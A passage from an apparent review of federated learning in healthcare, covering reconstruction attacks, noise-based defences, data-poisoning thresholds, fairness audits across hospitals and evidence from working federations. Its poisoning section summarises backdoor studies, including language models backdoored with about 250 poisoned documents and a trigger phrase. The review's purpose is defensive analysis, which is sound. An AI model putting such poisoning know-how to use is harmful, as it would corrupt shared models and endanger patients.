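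The way the model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, also affected how much the attack recovered. A vocabulary made for radiology may store "pneumothorax" as a single token, while a general one breaks it into several fragments that an attacker has to recover in the right order. In a sample of 100 discharge summaries, the attack recovered 18.1% of the distinct clinical terms with the radiology vocabulary, and 12.5% and 9.4% with two general ones. Patients' names and other direct identifiers had already been removed from the public reports, so the experiment doesn't measure how often the attack would reveal a name. A rare diagnosis or an unusual combination of procedures could still identify someone.

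Hospitals can detect this particular attack by comparing the model they receive with an agreed description, because the extra component increased the number of parameters by about 1.4%. Parampottupadam and colleagues say that common federated learning software doesn't require this check. They expect secure aggregation and privacy noise to reduce the leak substantially, but did not test either.

### Putting noise where reconstruction works best

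Standard DP-SGD adds the same amount of noise whichever images are in the batch, although some are easier to reconstruct than others. In two methods from 2025, each hospital first runs a reconstruction attack on its own images, then adds more noise where the attack works.

In the shadow defence that Jiang and colleagues propose, a generative network simulates an attacker by attempting to reconstruct each training image. The hospital adds more noise to the areas that the network reconstructs well, reduces it somewhat in the areas that the classifier relies on, and then trains on the noisy images. The researchers tested the method with nine simulated participants on chest X-rays and photographs of the retina. The table shows the results against an attack that also used a generative network. Lower similarity between the reconstruction and the original means better protection.

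| Defence | F1, X-rays | Similarity, X-rays | F1, retinas | Similarity, retinas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.978 | 0.486 | 0.870 | 0.411 |
| Differential privacy | 0.860 | 0.464 | 0.798 | 0.409 |
| Shadow defence | 0.967 | 0.286 | 0.861 | 0.245 |

In this table, differential privacy lowered F1 on the X-rays by 12 points and barely changed the reconstructions. But the comparison measures only how well one kind of attack can rebuild an image, and differential privacy also limits membership inference and attacks that nobody has invented yet. The shadow defence calculates its noise from the image and the generative network, and does not tie the amount to a privacy budget.

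Jiang and colleagues say the noise is hard to reverse unless the attacker knows how the hospital calculated it. They have published their code, but an attacker would also need to approximate the hospital's own generative network. The areas that matter most for diagnosis remain more exposed than the rest of the image; in the X-rays, similarity for these areas fell from 0.79 to 0.51.

Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity-Aware Differential Privacy for Federated Medical Imaging*, keep the overall privacy budget the same but divide it unevenly among images. Each hospital simulates gradient inversion on its images and scores how closely each reconstruction matches the original. Images that are easier to reconstruct get a smaller epsilon, and so more noise. On COVID-19 images with an overall epsilon of 1, the method reached 59% accuracy, compared with 42% and 45% for two existing methods,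 and the reconstructions matched the originals slightly less closely. An accuracy of 59% is still too low for a diagnostic tool.

Uneven protection is also harder to promise to patients, because a hospital can guarantee all of them only the weakest protection that any of them receives. A scan that resists reconstruction might still be easy to identify by membership inference, for example because it is unusual and has a strong influence on the model. Zheng and colleagues say the scores can account for several attacks, which would help if the hospital chooses the right attacks to include.

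The scoring step may leak information. In the published algorithm, the hospital scores the raw images without adding noise or counting the step against the privacy budget. The scores determine how much noise each image gets, so the amount of noise depends on private data. A full privacy guarantee would have to cover the scoring too.

### How many poisoned records it takes

Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026), in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, conclude from 41 earlier studies that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can compromise a healthcare model. By their account, typically at least 60% of inputs containing the attacker's trigger produce the response the attacker wants. They also argue that success depends on the number of poisoned samples rather than their share of the data, so a hospital can't protect itself by collecting more records.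 In their example, 250 poisoned images among a million, or 0.025%, are enough to make a model miss cancers in one group of patients.

They did no experiments of their own, and the references given for their figures provide only indirect support:

- **Medical imaging networks (100–500 samples, 70–95% success).** The reference is *BadNets* (Gu, Liu and colleagues, 2019), which planted backdoors in classifiers of handwritten digits and traffic signs.
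- **Vision transformers, a newer type of image network (200–400 samples, 65–85%).** The reference is a 2018 paper on "trojaning" neural networks. Researchers introduced vision transformers in 2020, so that paper can't be the source.
- **Federated training of language models (250 samples from one malicious participant, at least 60%).** The reference is *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (Wan, Wallace and colleagues, 2023), which did not study a federation.
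- **The claim that a fixed number is enough.** The strongest support is a 2025 study by Souly, Rando and colleagues. They found that about 250 malicious documents were enough for language models of very different sizes. In their main experiment, the backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

The table containing these figures lists ten supplementary references but doesn't match them to particular rows. *Amulet* reports a language-model backdoor that needed only 67 records, so the general warning still holds, but 250 images is not a measured threshold for an X-ray classifier.

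The claim that only the number of poisoned samples matters is even less certain in a federation. Abtahi and colleagues reason that a model trains on its data three to five times, so 250 poisoned samples produce 750 to 1,250 exposures, however much clean data there is. In federated averaging, those samples affect only one hospital's update, which the server averages with the others. If the Vietnamese collection in the running example contained all the poisoned images, its update would have a weight of 3.1%. A malicious hospital that controls its own software could enlarge its update to compensate, but a technician who can only add images to the archive could not. Abtahi and colleagues also write that small, specialised datasets are more vulnerable, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that only the number of poisoned samples matters.

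Abtahi and colleagues relied on expert judgement to develop eight hypothetical attack scenarios and to estimate how long an attack would go unnoticed. Their estimates are mostly six months to more than a year. They rate their confidence in five of the scenarios as medium and in three as low.

The scenarios are still useful as a warning that a backdoor could cause errors in only one group of patients, where staff may mistake them for familiar bias. Abtahi and colleagues suggest running several different models side by side and investigating any sudden increase in their disagreements for one group. Nobody has validated this in clinical use, and a disagreement may only mean that the newer model is better. A hospital in a federation could try a simple version by comparing the shared model with one trained only on its own records, which a malicious partner cannot poison.

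## Audits of which patients and hospitals lose accuracy

Differential privacy, adversarial training and robust aggregation can each reduce a model's accuracy more for some patients than for others, though for different reasons. A model can therefore fail one group of patients even without an attacker, and the failure can be hard to see in average accuracy. If children make up 5% of patients and the model's accuracy on them drops by 20 points, overall accuracy drops by only one point.

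### Clipping and noise weaken rare groups

Suppose a batch holds 95 records of adults and 5 of children, and the two groups' gradients for a parameter point in opposite directions. The model is already accurate on adults, so each adult's gradient has a length of 0.5, while each child's has a length of 10. Without clipping, the children's gradients add up to 50 and the adults' to 47.5, so the model improves on children. Clipping at $C=1$ leaves the adults' total at 47.5 but cuts the children's to 5.

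Noise makes this worse because its standard deviation is $\sigma C$ in every direction regardless of a group's size, while the group's contribution to the summed gradient is at most $C$ times its number of records in the batch. With σ = 1, a group with 100 records can contribute up to 100 times the noise's standard deviation, but a group with one record can contribute at most one standard deviation. Noise partly cancels over many steps, but rarer groups need more steps, and each step uses privacy budget.

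### Adversarial training costs most where diagnosis is already hard

In the earlier example of a classifier that detects pleural effusion from a single score, defending against an attacker raised the best threshold, especially in the Vietnamese collection, where effusions are rare. On unaltered images, the higher thresholds reduce the share of effusions found from 80% to 74% in CheXpert and from 28% to under 2% in the Vietnamese collection. Accuracy there stays at 96% to 97% because so few patients have an effusion.

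In Çelik and Güllü's heartbeat experiment, recall fell more than accuracy. The result fits this pattern, but it is evidence about rare types of heartbeat, not groups of patients.

### Robust aggregation can reject an honest hospital

Suppose four general hospitals and a children's hospital send honest updates for two parameters. The second parameter affects how the model reads the thymus, a gland that looks large on infants' X-rays. Krum scores each update by adding the squared distances to its two nearest neighbours (here in units of 0.0001) and keeps the update with the lowest score.

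| Hospital | Parameter 1 | Parameter 2 | Krum score |
|---|---|---|---|
| General A | 0.03 | 0.00 | 3 |
| General B | 0.02 | 0.01 | 3 |
| General C | 0.04 | −0.01 | 7 |
| General D | 0.03 | 0.01 | 2 |
| Children's | 0.02 | 0.30 | 1,683 |

A plain mean would move the second parameter by 0.062. Krum keeps General D's update, which moves the parameter by 0.01, and the median gives the same result. A trimmed mean moves it by 0.007. Centred clipping, with a limit of 0.05 around the median, moves it by 0.014 and so keeps a little of the children's hospital's influence.

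Adjusting the filter's cut-off doesn't solve the problem, because a malicious hospital could send the same update. The model never improves on infants, so the children's hospital keeps sending unusual updates and the filter keeps rejecting them.

Filters also excluded honest participants in the experiments by Grama and colleagues and by Karami and colleagues.

### Measures of unequal performance

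| Measure | Definition | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC gap | The difference between two groups in how well the model ranks ill patients above healthy ones | Whether one decision threshold suits both groups |
| Difference in missed diagnoses | The difference between two groups in the share of ill patients whom the model calls healthy | False alarms |
| Worst-hospital performance | The lowest score at any hospital | Minorities spread thinly across all hospitals |
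| Calibration by group | Whether, in each group, about 20% of the patients given a 20% risk are in fact ill | How well the model separates ill from healthy patients |

For groups $a$ and $b$, the difference in missed diagnoses is

$$\Pr(\hat Y=0\mid Y=1,A=a)-\Pr(\hat Y=0\mid Y=1,A=b)$$

where $Y$ is the true diagnosis (1 for ill), $\hat Y$ is the model's answer and $A$ is the patient's group. *Test-fairness deep learning with influence score* uses the equivalent difference in sensitivity, the share of ill patients found.

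Papers sometimes use "statistical parity difference" for different measures. *Differential privacy for medical deep learning* (Mohammadi, Vejdanihemmat and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the gap between groups in how often the model flags patients as ill. Even a perfect model would show such a gap if the disease were more common in one group. *Preserving fairness and diagnostic accuracy in private large-scale AI models* (Tayebi Arasteh, Ziller and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a gap in accuracy, which can hide missed diagnoses. Suppose 10 of 100 patients are ill in each of two groups, and the model misses five of them and raises five false alarms in one group, but misses all ten and raises no false alarms in the other. Accuracy is 90% in both groups, so this measure shows no gap.

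### The medical review and the chest X-ray studies

Of the 74 medical studies of differential privacy that Mohammadi and colleagues reviewed, only five checked how it affected different patient groups. All five used pooled data, so none tested a federation. They compared patients by age and sex, and only one also looked at race. Three of the five came from a team led by Soroosh Tayebi Arasteh, the review's last author.

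The preprint abstract of the review *Differential Privacy for Deep Learning in Medicine* (2025) stated that performance gaps due to privacy disproportionately affect demographic subgroups. The published abstract more cautiously reports that several studies found that differential privacy can widen such gaps, which is about as much as five studies can support.

The 2024 study by Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues used 193,311 chest X-rays of 45,016 patients in Aachen. Private training lowered the average AUC from 0.897 to 0.874 at an epsilon of 7.9, but it largely did not increase disparities by age, sex or other illnesses. According to Mohammadi and colleagues, the loss was largest for difficult diagnoses and did not depend on a group's size, and some under-represented groups did better with stronger privacy.

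These results suggest that making up a small share of the data need not harm a group if the dataset is large. A group that made up 1% of this study's 153,502 training images would still have about 1,500. The researchers had also pretrained the network on 210,652 public X-rays, so it had less left to learn about any group during private training. But all the Aachen images came from one institution, and the privacy guarantee covered single images rather than whole patients, who had more than four images each on average.

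A second X-ray study by the same team tested private models on patients from other institutions. The AUCs ranged from 0.67 to 0.89 with an epsilon of about 1 or 10, and from 0.68 to 0.90 without privacy. In the team's study of speech recordings, however, privacy noise harmed some age groups disproportionately. According to Mohammadi and colleagues, speech and some other kinds of data are more vulnerable largely because the datasets are smaller and the inputs more varied.

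### Thirteen cities in one federation

In *HIV-PrivFed*, Rahman, Adarbah and colleagues (2026) audited a federation whose participants differed naturally. They used a 2013–2014 survey of men who have sex with men in 13 European cities and treated each city as a participant, with 59 to 127 men in its training data. The model estimated each man's HIV risk from his questionnaire answers. Each city had its own epsilon, and the table gives the largest.

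| Largest epsilon | AUC |
|---|---|
| No noise, clipping only | 0.651 |
| 92.9 | 0.650 |
| 22.1 | 0.629 |
| 8 | 0.553 |
| 4 | 0.524 |
| 1 | 0.523 |

Models that each city trained alone, without privacy protection, averaged 0.565, so joining the federation at an epsilon of 8 had no detectable benefit. The share of infections found also varied from 12% to 73% across five training runs that differed only in their random numbers.

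The main city-by-city audit compares an ordinary model with a private one whose largest epsilon was 92.9. These are six of the cities:

| City | Infected men in the test | Infections found, ordinary → private | AUC, ordinary → private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brighton | 34 | 54% → 74% | 0.64 → 0.67 |
| Barcelona | 31 | 31% → 55% | 0.50 → 0.58 |
| Bucharest | 18 | 26% → 31% | 0.55 → 0.59 |
| Verona | 16 | 47% → 64% | 0.78 → 0.78 |
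| Sofia | 8 | 7% → 40% | 0.47 → 0.58 |
| Vilnius | 4 | 25% → 30% | 0.59 → 0.65 |

The private model found more infections than the ordinary model in all six cities, but privacy was not the reason. Rahman and colleagues had tuned the private model's learning rate, while the ordinary model's city figures match those of its untuned version. The private model also raised more false alarms. It cleared 64% of uninfected men overall, compared with 77% for the untuned ordinary model.

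An audit needs several measures, as the results from Verona and Brighton show. The ordinary model ranked men by infection risk much more accurately in Verona than in Brighton, but it found a smaller share of the infections in Verona because both cities used the same decision threshold.

The share of infections found differed between the best and worst cities by 47 percentage points for the ordinary model and 48 for the private one, and Rahman and colleagues found no clear effect of privacy on these gaps. Chance could explain much of both gaps. If each of 13 cities had ten infected men and the model's true detection rate were 50% everywhere, the best and worst cities would typically still differ by about 50 points. The private model's epsilon of 92.9 also gives no meaningful protection, so this comparison doesn't show how much accuracy each city would lose under a meaningful privacy budget.

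### Why a small hospital spends its privacy budget faster

A hospital with $n_k$ records that uses batches of about $B$ samples a fraction $q=B/n_k$ of its records at each step. One pass through its data takes $1/q$ steps, so $P$ passes take $P/q$. Putting these values into Abadi and colleagues' theorem gives

$$\varepsilon\ \propto\ \frac{q}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{P}{q}}=\frac{1}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{PB}{n_k}}$$

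A hospital with a quarter as many records as another has twice the epsilon after the same number of passes over its data. It takes fewer steps, but each patient is much more likely to be in any given batch.

The training data included only 59 men from Bucharest, and each had a 50% chance of being in any batch. Bucharest's epsilon was 92.9, the weakest privacy guarantee of any city, compared with 66.1 for most of the others. Rahman and colleagues calculated that epsilon would have been 20.4 for a site with 1,000 men and 5.2 for one with 10,000. Even with Bucharest's weak guarantee, the private model missed more than two-thirds of the infections there.

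Reducing Bucharest's batch setting from 32 to 8 would halve its epsilon, but each average gradient would contain four times as much noise. Merging the cities into two large participants lowered the largest epsilon to about 25, but cities would have to pool their records, which federated learning is meant to avoid.

### Fairness and attacks in Parkinson's disease

Muhammad, Ghergherehchi and colleagues studied fairness and attacks together in *Trustworthy AI for medical decisions* (2026), using about 1,080 people's records to detect Parkinson's disease. They did not use federated learning, and their two attacks corrupted the data instead of slightly altering inputs to a finished model. One flipped 5% of the training labels. The other, which they call label leakage, added a column that matched a sensitive attribute, such as race, 90% of the time.

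The paper concludes that the attacks reduced both accuracy and fairness, but its tables support this only in part. In the label-flipping test, a decision tree's accuracy fell from 81.5% to 71.1% in the racial analysis. The racial gap in positive predictions shrank from 46 points to 10.5, although the paper describes this as reduced fairness. In the label-leakage test, a random forest's accuracy fell from 88.5% to 60.5% and the racial gap widened from 12 points to 40. The captions for both tests attribute the difference between the table columns to a fairness correction, so the effect of the attacks is unclear.

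Some of the study's figures contradict each other. For the unattacked decision tree, one table gives a recall of 70% and a true positive rate of 5%, although the two terms mean the same thing. The study is therefore weak evidence about how attacks affect different groups.

The results for a small neural network are more coherent. Muhammad and colleagues used adversarial debiasing, which typically trains a second network to guess a person's group from the first network's output, and trains the first to make that guess fail. Debiasing reduced the racial gap in detection from 11.1 points to 5.0 and lowered accuracy from 76.3% to 74.9%. Despite its name, the method does not defend against adversarial examples.

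### Personalised models

A hospital with unusual patients can keep a personal version of the model. In Ditto, a method included in the survey by Annapareddy, Preston and Fox (2023), in *Fairness and Privacy in Federated Learning and Their Implications in Healthcare*, hospital $k$ chooses personal parameters $v$ that minimise

$$\ell_k(v)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert v-w\rVert^2$$

where $\ell_k$ is the loss on its own patients, $w$ is the shared model and λ sets how closely the personal model must follow it. Suppose the children's hospital's own data favour a change of 0.30 in the second parameter, but the filtered shared model changes by only 0.01. With the simple loss $(v-0.30)^2/2$, the personal change is 0.155 if λ is 1, and 0.27 if λ is 0.1.

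The server can then filter strictly with less harm to the children's hospital. The hospital never sends out its personal model, so the other hospitals learn nothing extra from it. But personalisation does little for children treated at general hospitals, where they are a small minority. A small hospital may also have too few records to adapt the model reliably. When Rahman and colleagues gave each city its own decision threshold, the gap in infections found rose from 47 to 50 points and the gap in false alarms rose from 22 to 33. Each threshold depended on only 4 to 34 infected men.

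### Giving some groups more weight

Another remedy changes the shared model's training objective. Annapareddy and colleagues describe bounded group loss, which caps the average loss for each group without requiring the losses to be equal. They also describe agnostic federated learning, which prepares the model for different mixtures of participants and works best in small federations.

These methods can conflict with the other protections. If the server gives more weight to hospitals with high losses, a malicious hospital can gain influence by reporting a high loss. Weighting patients' gradients also interferes with differential privacy. If a hospital multiplies children's gradients by five before clipping, clipping cancels the increase for any gradient already at the limit. If it multiplies them after clipping, one child's record can change the sum by up to $5C$, so the hospital needs five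 times as much noise for the same epsilon. Without the extra noise, children would have weaker privacy than other patients.

Mohammadi and colleagues consider group-aware clipping promising, but raising the clipping limit for one group means either adding more noise or accepting weaker privacy. They found almost no medical studies that combined differential privacy with fairness-aware training.

Weights can also reveal information about patients. Rahman and colleagues calculated their weights from each city's number of infected men, and acknowledge that their privacy accounting does not cover this step. Giving a rare diagnosis more weight can also distort calibration. In Rahman and colleagues' class-weighted logistic regression on pooled data, predicted risks differed from actual rates by an average of 34 percentage points.

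Creating extra examples of the rare class did not help either. Rahman and colleagues generated 931 artificial records of infected men by interpolating between real ones, which lowered the AUC of all ten conventional classifiers they tested on pooled data.

### Auditing when group labels are hidden

Auditors need to know which group each patient belongs to, but hospitals may not record race or may be unable to share it, and the law restricts how they can use such data. Small counts can also identify people. For example, a report that the model missed three of the four infected men in Vilnius reveals a lot about those four.

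Hospitals can also protect audit results with differential privacy. With an epsilon of 1, the standard (Laplace) noise for a count has a standard deviation of about 1.4 patients. This adds an error of about 35 percentage points to the rate of missed diagnoses in a group of four ill patients, but only about four points in a group of 35. With more than about eight ill patients, ordinary sampling error can be larger than the privacy noise. The noise becomes a serious problem when an audit reports many counts for the same patients. If 20 counts share an epsilon of 1 equally, each needs noise with a standard deviation of about 28 patients.

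Secure aggregation can add up missed diagnoses across hospitals without revealing any hospital's count. This helps auditors assess a minority group that has too few patients at any one site, but it also hides which hospital has the problem. Each hospital would also have to check its own results, and the others would have to trust its report.

Removing group labels doesn't stop a model from treating groups differently. Yang, Zhang and colleagues note in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024) that AI can infer demographic information from chest X-rays. An auditor could use such a model to guess the missing labels, but wrong guesses would make disparities look smaller. If two groups are equally large and the guesses are right 80% of the time, with errors unrelated to the diagnosis, a true gap of 20 points would appear as 12. Guessing a patient's race from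 a scan also creates sensitive data that the hospital had chosen not to collect.

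## Evidence from working hospital federations

In most of the experiments described so far, one research team held all the data and divided them among simulated hospitals. In a working federation, each hospital prepares its own records and trains the model on its own computers. Published accounts of working federations are much rarer. Malpetti, Scutari and colleagues (2025), in *Technical and legal aspects of federated learning in bioinformatics*, write that earlier reviews of biomedical federated learning mostly considered simulations.

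Even systems built for real hospitals are often published before they are deployed there. In *Personalized Federated Framework for OMOP-CDM MultiHospital Data*, Manjah, Remacle and colleagues present software that lets each hospital keep its own version of a model for predicting readmission within 30 days. They tested it on a public set of patient records, which they split up themselves, and on synthetic patients. They say deployment at several real sites is ongoing.

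### Two early federations

*Federated learning for predicting clinical outcomes in patients with COVID-19* (Dayan, Roth and Zhong, 2021) describes EXAM, a model that 20 institutions on four continents trained during the pandemic. It uses a chest X-ray and 19 items from the patient's record to predict how much oxygen support the patient will need after one and three days. For the one-day prediction, models that institutions trained alone had an average AUC of 0.795 on their own patients and 0.667 on patients from all the sites. EXAM's average was 0.920. The institutions had not carefully harmonised their data beforehand, so the result is good evidence that federated averaging can work despite the differences between real hospitals.

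EXAM also did well at three hospitals that took no part in training, with an average AUC of 0.944 for the one-day prediction. This was a fairly easy test of whether it works elsewhere, because all three hospitals are in Massachusetts and five of the training sites were in the Boston area. The chip maker NVIDIA organised the study and employed many of its authors.

Dayan and colleagues' supplement lists between 24 and 2,994 cases per site, and the three largest sites held 53% of the total. By the formula given earlier, the smallest site would have about 11 times the epsilon of the largest if both used the same noise, batch size and number of passes over their data. Accuracy at that site is also hard to measure, because a site with 24 cases can spare only a few for testing.

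The second federation, FeTS, trained a model to outline glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour, on MRI scans. *Federated learning enables big data for rare cancer boundary detection* (Pati, Baid and colleagues, 2022) reports data from 6,314 patients at 71 sites. Of these sites, 49 trained the model on their own computers, 16 contributed through a public dataset of 231 patients, and six supplied only test data. Each training site also set aside a fifth of its patients, so the model learned from roughly 4,600 people.

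Pati and colleagues measured the overlap between the model's outlines and the reference outlines on a scale from 0 to 1. On the training sites' validation patients, the federated model improved the overlap for the tumour core, the part that matters most to surgeons, by 33%, from 0.62 to about 0.82. For the whole tumour, the paper reports a 16% improvement in its results section but 23% in its abstract. On patients from the six test sites, the overlap improved by 27% for the tumour core and 16% for the whole tumour.

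These gains are relative to a starting model trained on just 185 patients. The evidence that every additional hospital helped is weaker. On a held-out test set, an intermediate model trained on data from 35 sites did about as well as the final model, with no statistically significant difference. The final model also did not significantly outperform a combination of four models that the largest sites had each trained alone. Pati and colleagues still conclude that large sites can benefit from collaborating. They also point out that the four local models had an advantage because each started from the public model, which was trained on varied data.

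A later competition, reported in *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms*, used the same kind of scans. It compared ways of combining updates in simulated federations, then tested the finished models on data held at 32 institutions. The models worked well on average but failed on some kinds of data.

### Networks active in 2025 and 2026

More recent networks have mostly described their platforms and have published few clinical results so far. The Cancer AI Alliance, a group of US cancer centres, launched a federated platform in 2025 after one year of work. According to HIT Consultant (2025), its backers include Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA. In February 2026, King's College London and the Guy's and St Thomas' hospital trust released the open-source platform FLIP with the company deepc (deepc, 2026).

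In Germany, TU Dresden describes a 2026 study that trained models on surgical videos using swarm learning, a form of decentralised training. The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology's *Föderiertes Lernen* (2026) announces work on developing AI jointly across hospitals. Fraunhofer ISI's *Is the future of AI really federated?* (2025) calls the market prospects of federated learning unclear despite recent growth.

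Canada's Digital Health and Discovery Platform was still in development in October 2026. The platform's *A health data sharing platform putting federated learning into action* describes a central hub that will show researchers what data each hospital holds, such as table names, record counts and the dates covered. Researchers will then need approval from each hospital whose data they want to use, and the analysis will run on that hospital's own system. The platform's developers acknowledge that even these summaries, or a trained model, could reveal sensitive information.

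*A Pragmatic Framework for Federated Learning Risk and Governance* (Bottomly, Barnes and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules for academic hospitals based on the first year of the US National Cancer Institute's prototype network.

The table compares these last two networks with EXAM and FeTS. "Not stated" means the cited results or description do not give the detail, so a federation may still have used the protection.

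| | EXAM (2021) | FeTS (2022) | US cancer prototype (2026) | Canadian platform (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sites | 20 | 49 training, 6 testing, 16 through public data | Not stated | Not stated |
| Patients | 16,148 | 6,314 | Not stated | Not stated |
| Task | Predicting oxygen needs | Outlining brain tumours | Trying out a research network | Finding and analysing records across hospitals |
| Result | AUC of 0.920, against 0.795 for local models | Overlap 16% to 33% better than the starting model | Proposed governance rules | In development |
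| Differential privacy | Tested sharing only part of each update; epsilon not stated | Discussed as an option | Available in the software; use not stated | Not stated; privacy protections still being tested |
| Secure aggregation | Not stated | Not stated; used encrypted connections and secure enclaves | Homomorphic encryption available; use not stated | Not stated; privacy protections still being tested |
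| Robust aggregation | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Adversarial training | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Contracts and access control | Not stated | Trusted sites, verified through personal contact | Each role gets the least access it needs (proposed) | Central login; each hospital approves access |

FeTS relied mainly on knowing its members. Pati and colleagues considered encrypted connections and secure enclaves sufficient because the sites trusted one another. They listed differential privacy as one option for future federations but warned that it can make a model less useful.

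Dayan and colleagues found that the EXAM model did about as well when sites shared only 25% of their weight updates, and they describe this under the heading of differential privacy. But withholding the other 75% does not by itself provide differential privacy, because the updates that are shared can still depend heavily on one patient.

### Do hospitals train at an epsilon of 1 to 3?

In their position paper, Allouah and colleagues describe healthcare federations as combining secure aggregation with differential privacy at an epsilon of, for example, 1 to 3. If this were standard practice, it would be a useful benchmark for a new federation. Under the earlier assumptions, membership guesses can be at most 73% accurate at an epsilon of 1 and 95% accurate at an epsilon of 3.

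The evidence does not show that this range is typical. Allouah and colleagues do not name a federation that used it. They support their claim that hospitals use a low epsilon by citing *The Future of Digital Health with Federated Learning* (2020), which says that privacy noise may be needed and calls it an active area of research. Neither EXAM's results nor the FeTS paper's discussion of privacy gives an epsilon.

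*A Robust Framework for Secure Cardiovascular Risk Prediction* (2026) contradicts the range. It uses a higher epsilon, about 13.4, and says that several published healthcare frameworks use values between 5 and 20. These frameworks are not necessarily working federations either, so neither range is established practice.

The paper's defence of its choice is weak. It argues that an epsilon between 10 and 15 is enough to stop a server from reconstructing exact records. That may be true of some reconstruction attacks, but at an epsilon of 13.4 the formal limit on membership guesses is above 99.999%, which is practically no limit. The paper also says that an epsilon below 1 typically reduces a model for this kind of task to random guessing, but X-ray models have done better with only slightly weaker privacy. In the simulated federation of Ziegler and colleagues, one network still had an AUC of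 0.800 at an epsilon of 1.

Bottomly and colleagues recommend choosing epsilon by experiment. Hospitals would first train on similar but less sensitive data, such as public cancer records, and then use the lowest epsilon that leaves the model accurate enough. If no acceptably low value works, they should reconsider the model or whether to use federated learning at all. But the chosen value may not suit every hospital. Bottomly and colleagues cite a study of intensive-care records in which researchers struggled to get good performance whether they used the same settings everywhere or different ones for each site.

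*Toward Production-Ready Federated Learning in Healthcare* (2026) describes secure aggregation as the most practical starting point for many hospital federations, with differential privacy added when an organisation needs a formal guarantee. It rates the accuracy loss from the noise this adds as medium to high.

### Staff, computers and agreements

Hospitals that join a federation have to let outside software run next to their patient records, and getting permission for this can take longer than any other step. In *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning*, Ellrott, Malladi and colleagues (2026) advise discussing this with IT and security teams as early as possible. The hospital often has to make exceptions to its security rules, for example to open network connections to other institutions. Someone then has to monitor those connections for as long as the federation runs.

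Pati and colleagues had the same experience with FeTS. Security officers at the participating sites interviewed the organisers and could inspect the source code more easily because the software was open source. The organisers then tested the network at each site, trained staff to outline tumours consistently and answered many emails and calls. Pati and colleagues warn that this amount of coordination will remain a "huge roadblock" without better automated tools.

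Neither group quantifies the staff hours. The Cancer AI Alliance's year of preparation roughly indicates the timescale, but few hospital groups have comparable technology partners.

Preparing data is also slow. Ellrott and colleagues say that cleaning, formatting and checking data often determine how fast a project moves. They suggest starting with two sites and a public or synthetic dataset that both can inspect, then moving to restricted records. Once training uses those records, nobody can look at all the data together, so an error at one hospital is much harder to trace. In a survey of the FeTS training sites, 96% considered the detailed instructions for preparing data essential.

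The computing requirements are more manageable. Of the FeTS sites surveyed, 88% used a dedicated workstation. Malpetti and colleagues report that most federations have exchanged a few megabytes at a time, and up to 150 MB for large image models, though slow responses can leave expensive processors idle.

Bottomly and colleagues cite NVIDIA tests in which homomorphic encryption made training take 20% longer and messages 15 times larger, which would increase a 150 MB update to about 2.3 GB. Unlike the checking protocols discussed earlier, this encryption does not filter out bad updates.

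Each hospital also pays for the computing that other members request. Ellrott and colleagues warn that a partner could run up a large cloud bill for a hospital, even by accident, and recommend usage limits or an agreement to share costs. They also advise members to agree in advance what happens when a patient withdraws consent, a hospital leaves or someone discovers a poisoned update. Members may need to restore an earlier model, so they have to keep old versions and record which data each one used.

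Control over the code also causes conflict. Developers want to correct the model quickly at every site, but hospital administrators may see unfamiliar code as a threat to their records. If administrators block it, the developers depend on hospital staff for every change. Bottomly and colleagues recommend giving each person only the access their role requires and, when the data are sensitive, carefully vetting the people with the most powerful roles.

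### How realistic are the threats?

Some practitioners doubt that a hospital would carry out the laboratory attacks described earlier. Bottomly and colleagues call a malicious individual inside an academic hospital "a low-probability scenario" and worry more about federations with external partners. Unlike phone users, who are anonymous to one another, members of a hospital federation know one another and usually sign contracts, so a hospital that sabotaged the model would risk legal action and damage to its reputation.

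Malpetti and colleagues similarly argue that privacy studies in which researchers identify individuals from a model assume unrealistic access to the model and data, and that ordinary security measures would make such attacks difficult. This is a fair criticism of attacks that require a patient's genetic data in advance. It applies less to gradient inversion, because without secure aggregation or similar protection the server receives each hospital's update during normal training.

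Arguments for taking attacks seriously often start with a financial motive. Darzi and colleagues suggested that someone could alter a scan to get a false insurance claim approved. Contracts between hospitals do little to prevent this, because the fraud happens after deployment and the person committing it may have no connection with the federation. The sceptics' argument therefore applies mainly to poisoning by a member, and is not a reason to skip tests with altered images if the finished model will influence payments.

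Even for poisoning, contracts have limits, because they bind a hospital but not an intruder who takes over its computers. Bottomly and colleagues warn that such an intruder could corrupt the shared model or try to reconstruct other hospitals' data. Contracts are also harder to rely on in larger federations, where *The Future of Digital Health with Federated Learning* considers it impractical to enforce an agreement that guarantees every member's good behaviour. Malpetti and colleagues, despite their doubts about re-identification, advise designers to treat all parties as untrusted.

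Documented attacks would help settle the dispute, but Pati, Ellrott, Bottomly and their colleagues all discuss attacks as risks to prepare for and describe no deliberate attack on a clinical federation. Allouah and colleagues say that researchers reproduced a backdoor attack on Google's phone keyboard at production scale. However, the title of the paper they cite is about the keyboard's privacy, and the keyboard is not a clinical system.

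The lack of reported attacks is only weak evidence that federations are safe. Attackers have had little to gain so far, because few federated models are known to affect patient care or payments. For example, when Dayan and colleagues published EXAM, it needed further validation before clinical use. Attackers would have a stronger financial motive if hospitals and insurers began to act on the outputs of such models.

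A federation might also fail to notice an attack. In FeTS, one hospital with 46 patients, Site 48, trained on incorrectly drawn tumour outlines. The organisers could detect errors during training only if the errors substantially lowered the overall score, which these did not. They found the problem after training, when the model scored unusually badly at that site. The shared model kept improving, probably because the site held less than 1% of the training sites' patients, but Pati and colleagues do not know how much better it would have been without the faulty data.

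Site 48's errors were apparently accidental, and a deliberate attacker could have been harder to catch. The organisers found the site through its low validation scores. An attacker could avoid low scores by keeping its own validation data clean or by planting a backdoor that affects only marked scans. Pati and colleagues recommend automatic alerts when a site's score is unusually low. These alerts would catch honest mistakes like Site 48's, which are so far better documented than attacks, and hospitals could run them locally to reveal less about their patients.

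## What the law and regulators require of the design

EU and US law require hospitals to protect patient data and to make medical AI safe, but neither requires differential privacy, secure aggregation or adversarial training. The laws set goals, such as an "appropriate" level of robustness, and leave hospitals to choose methods and justify them. Regulators' guidance is more specific but not binding.

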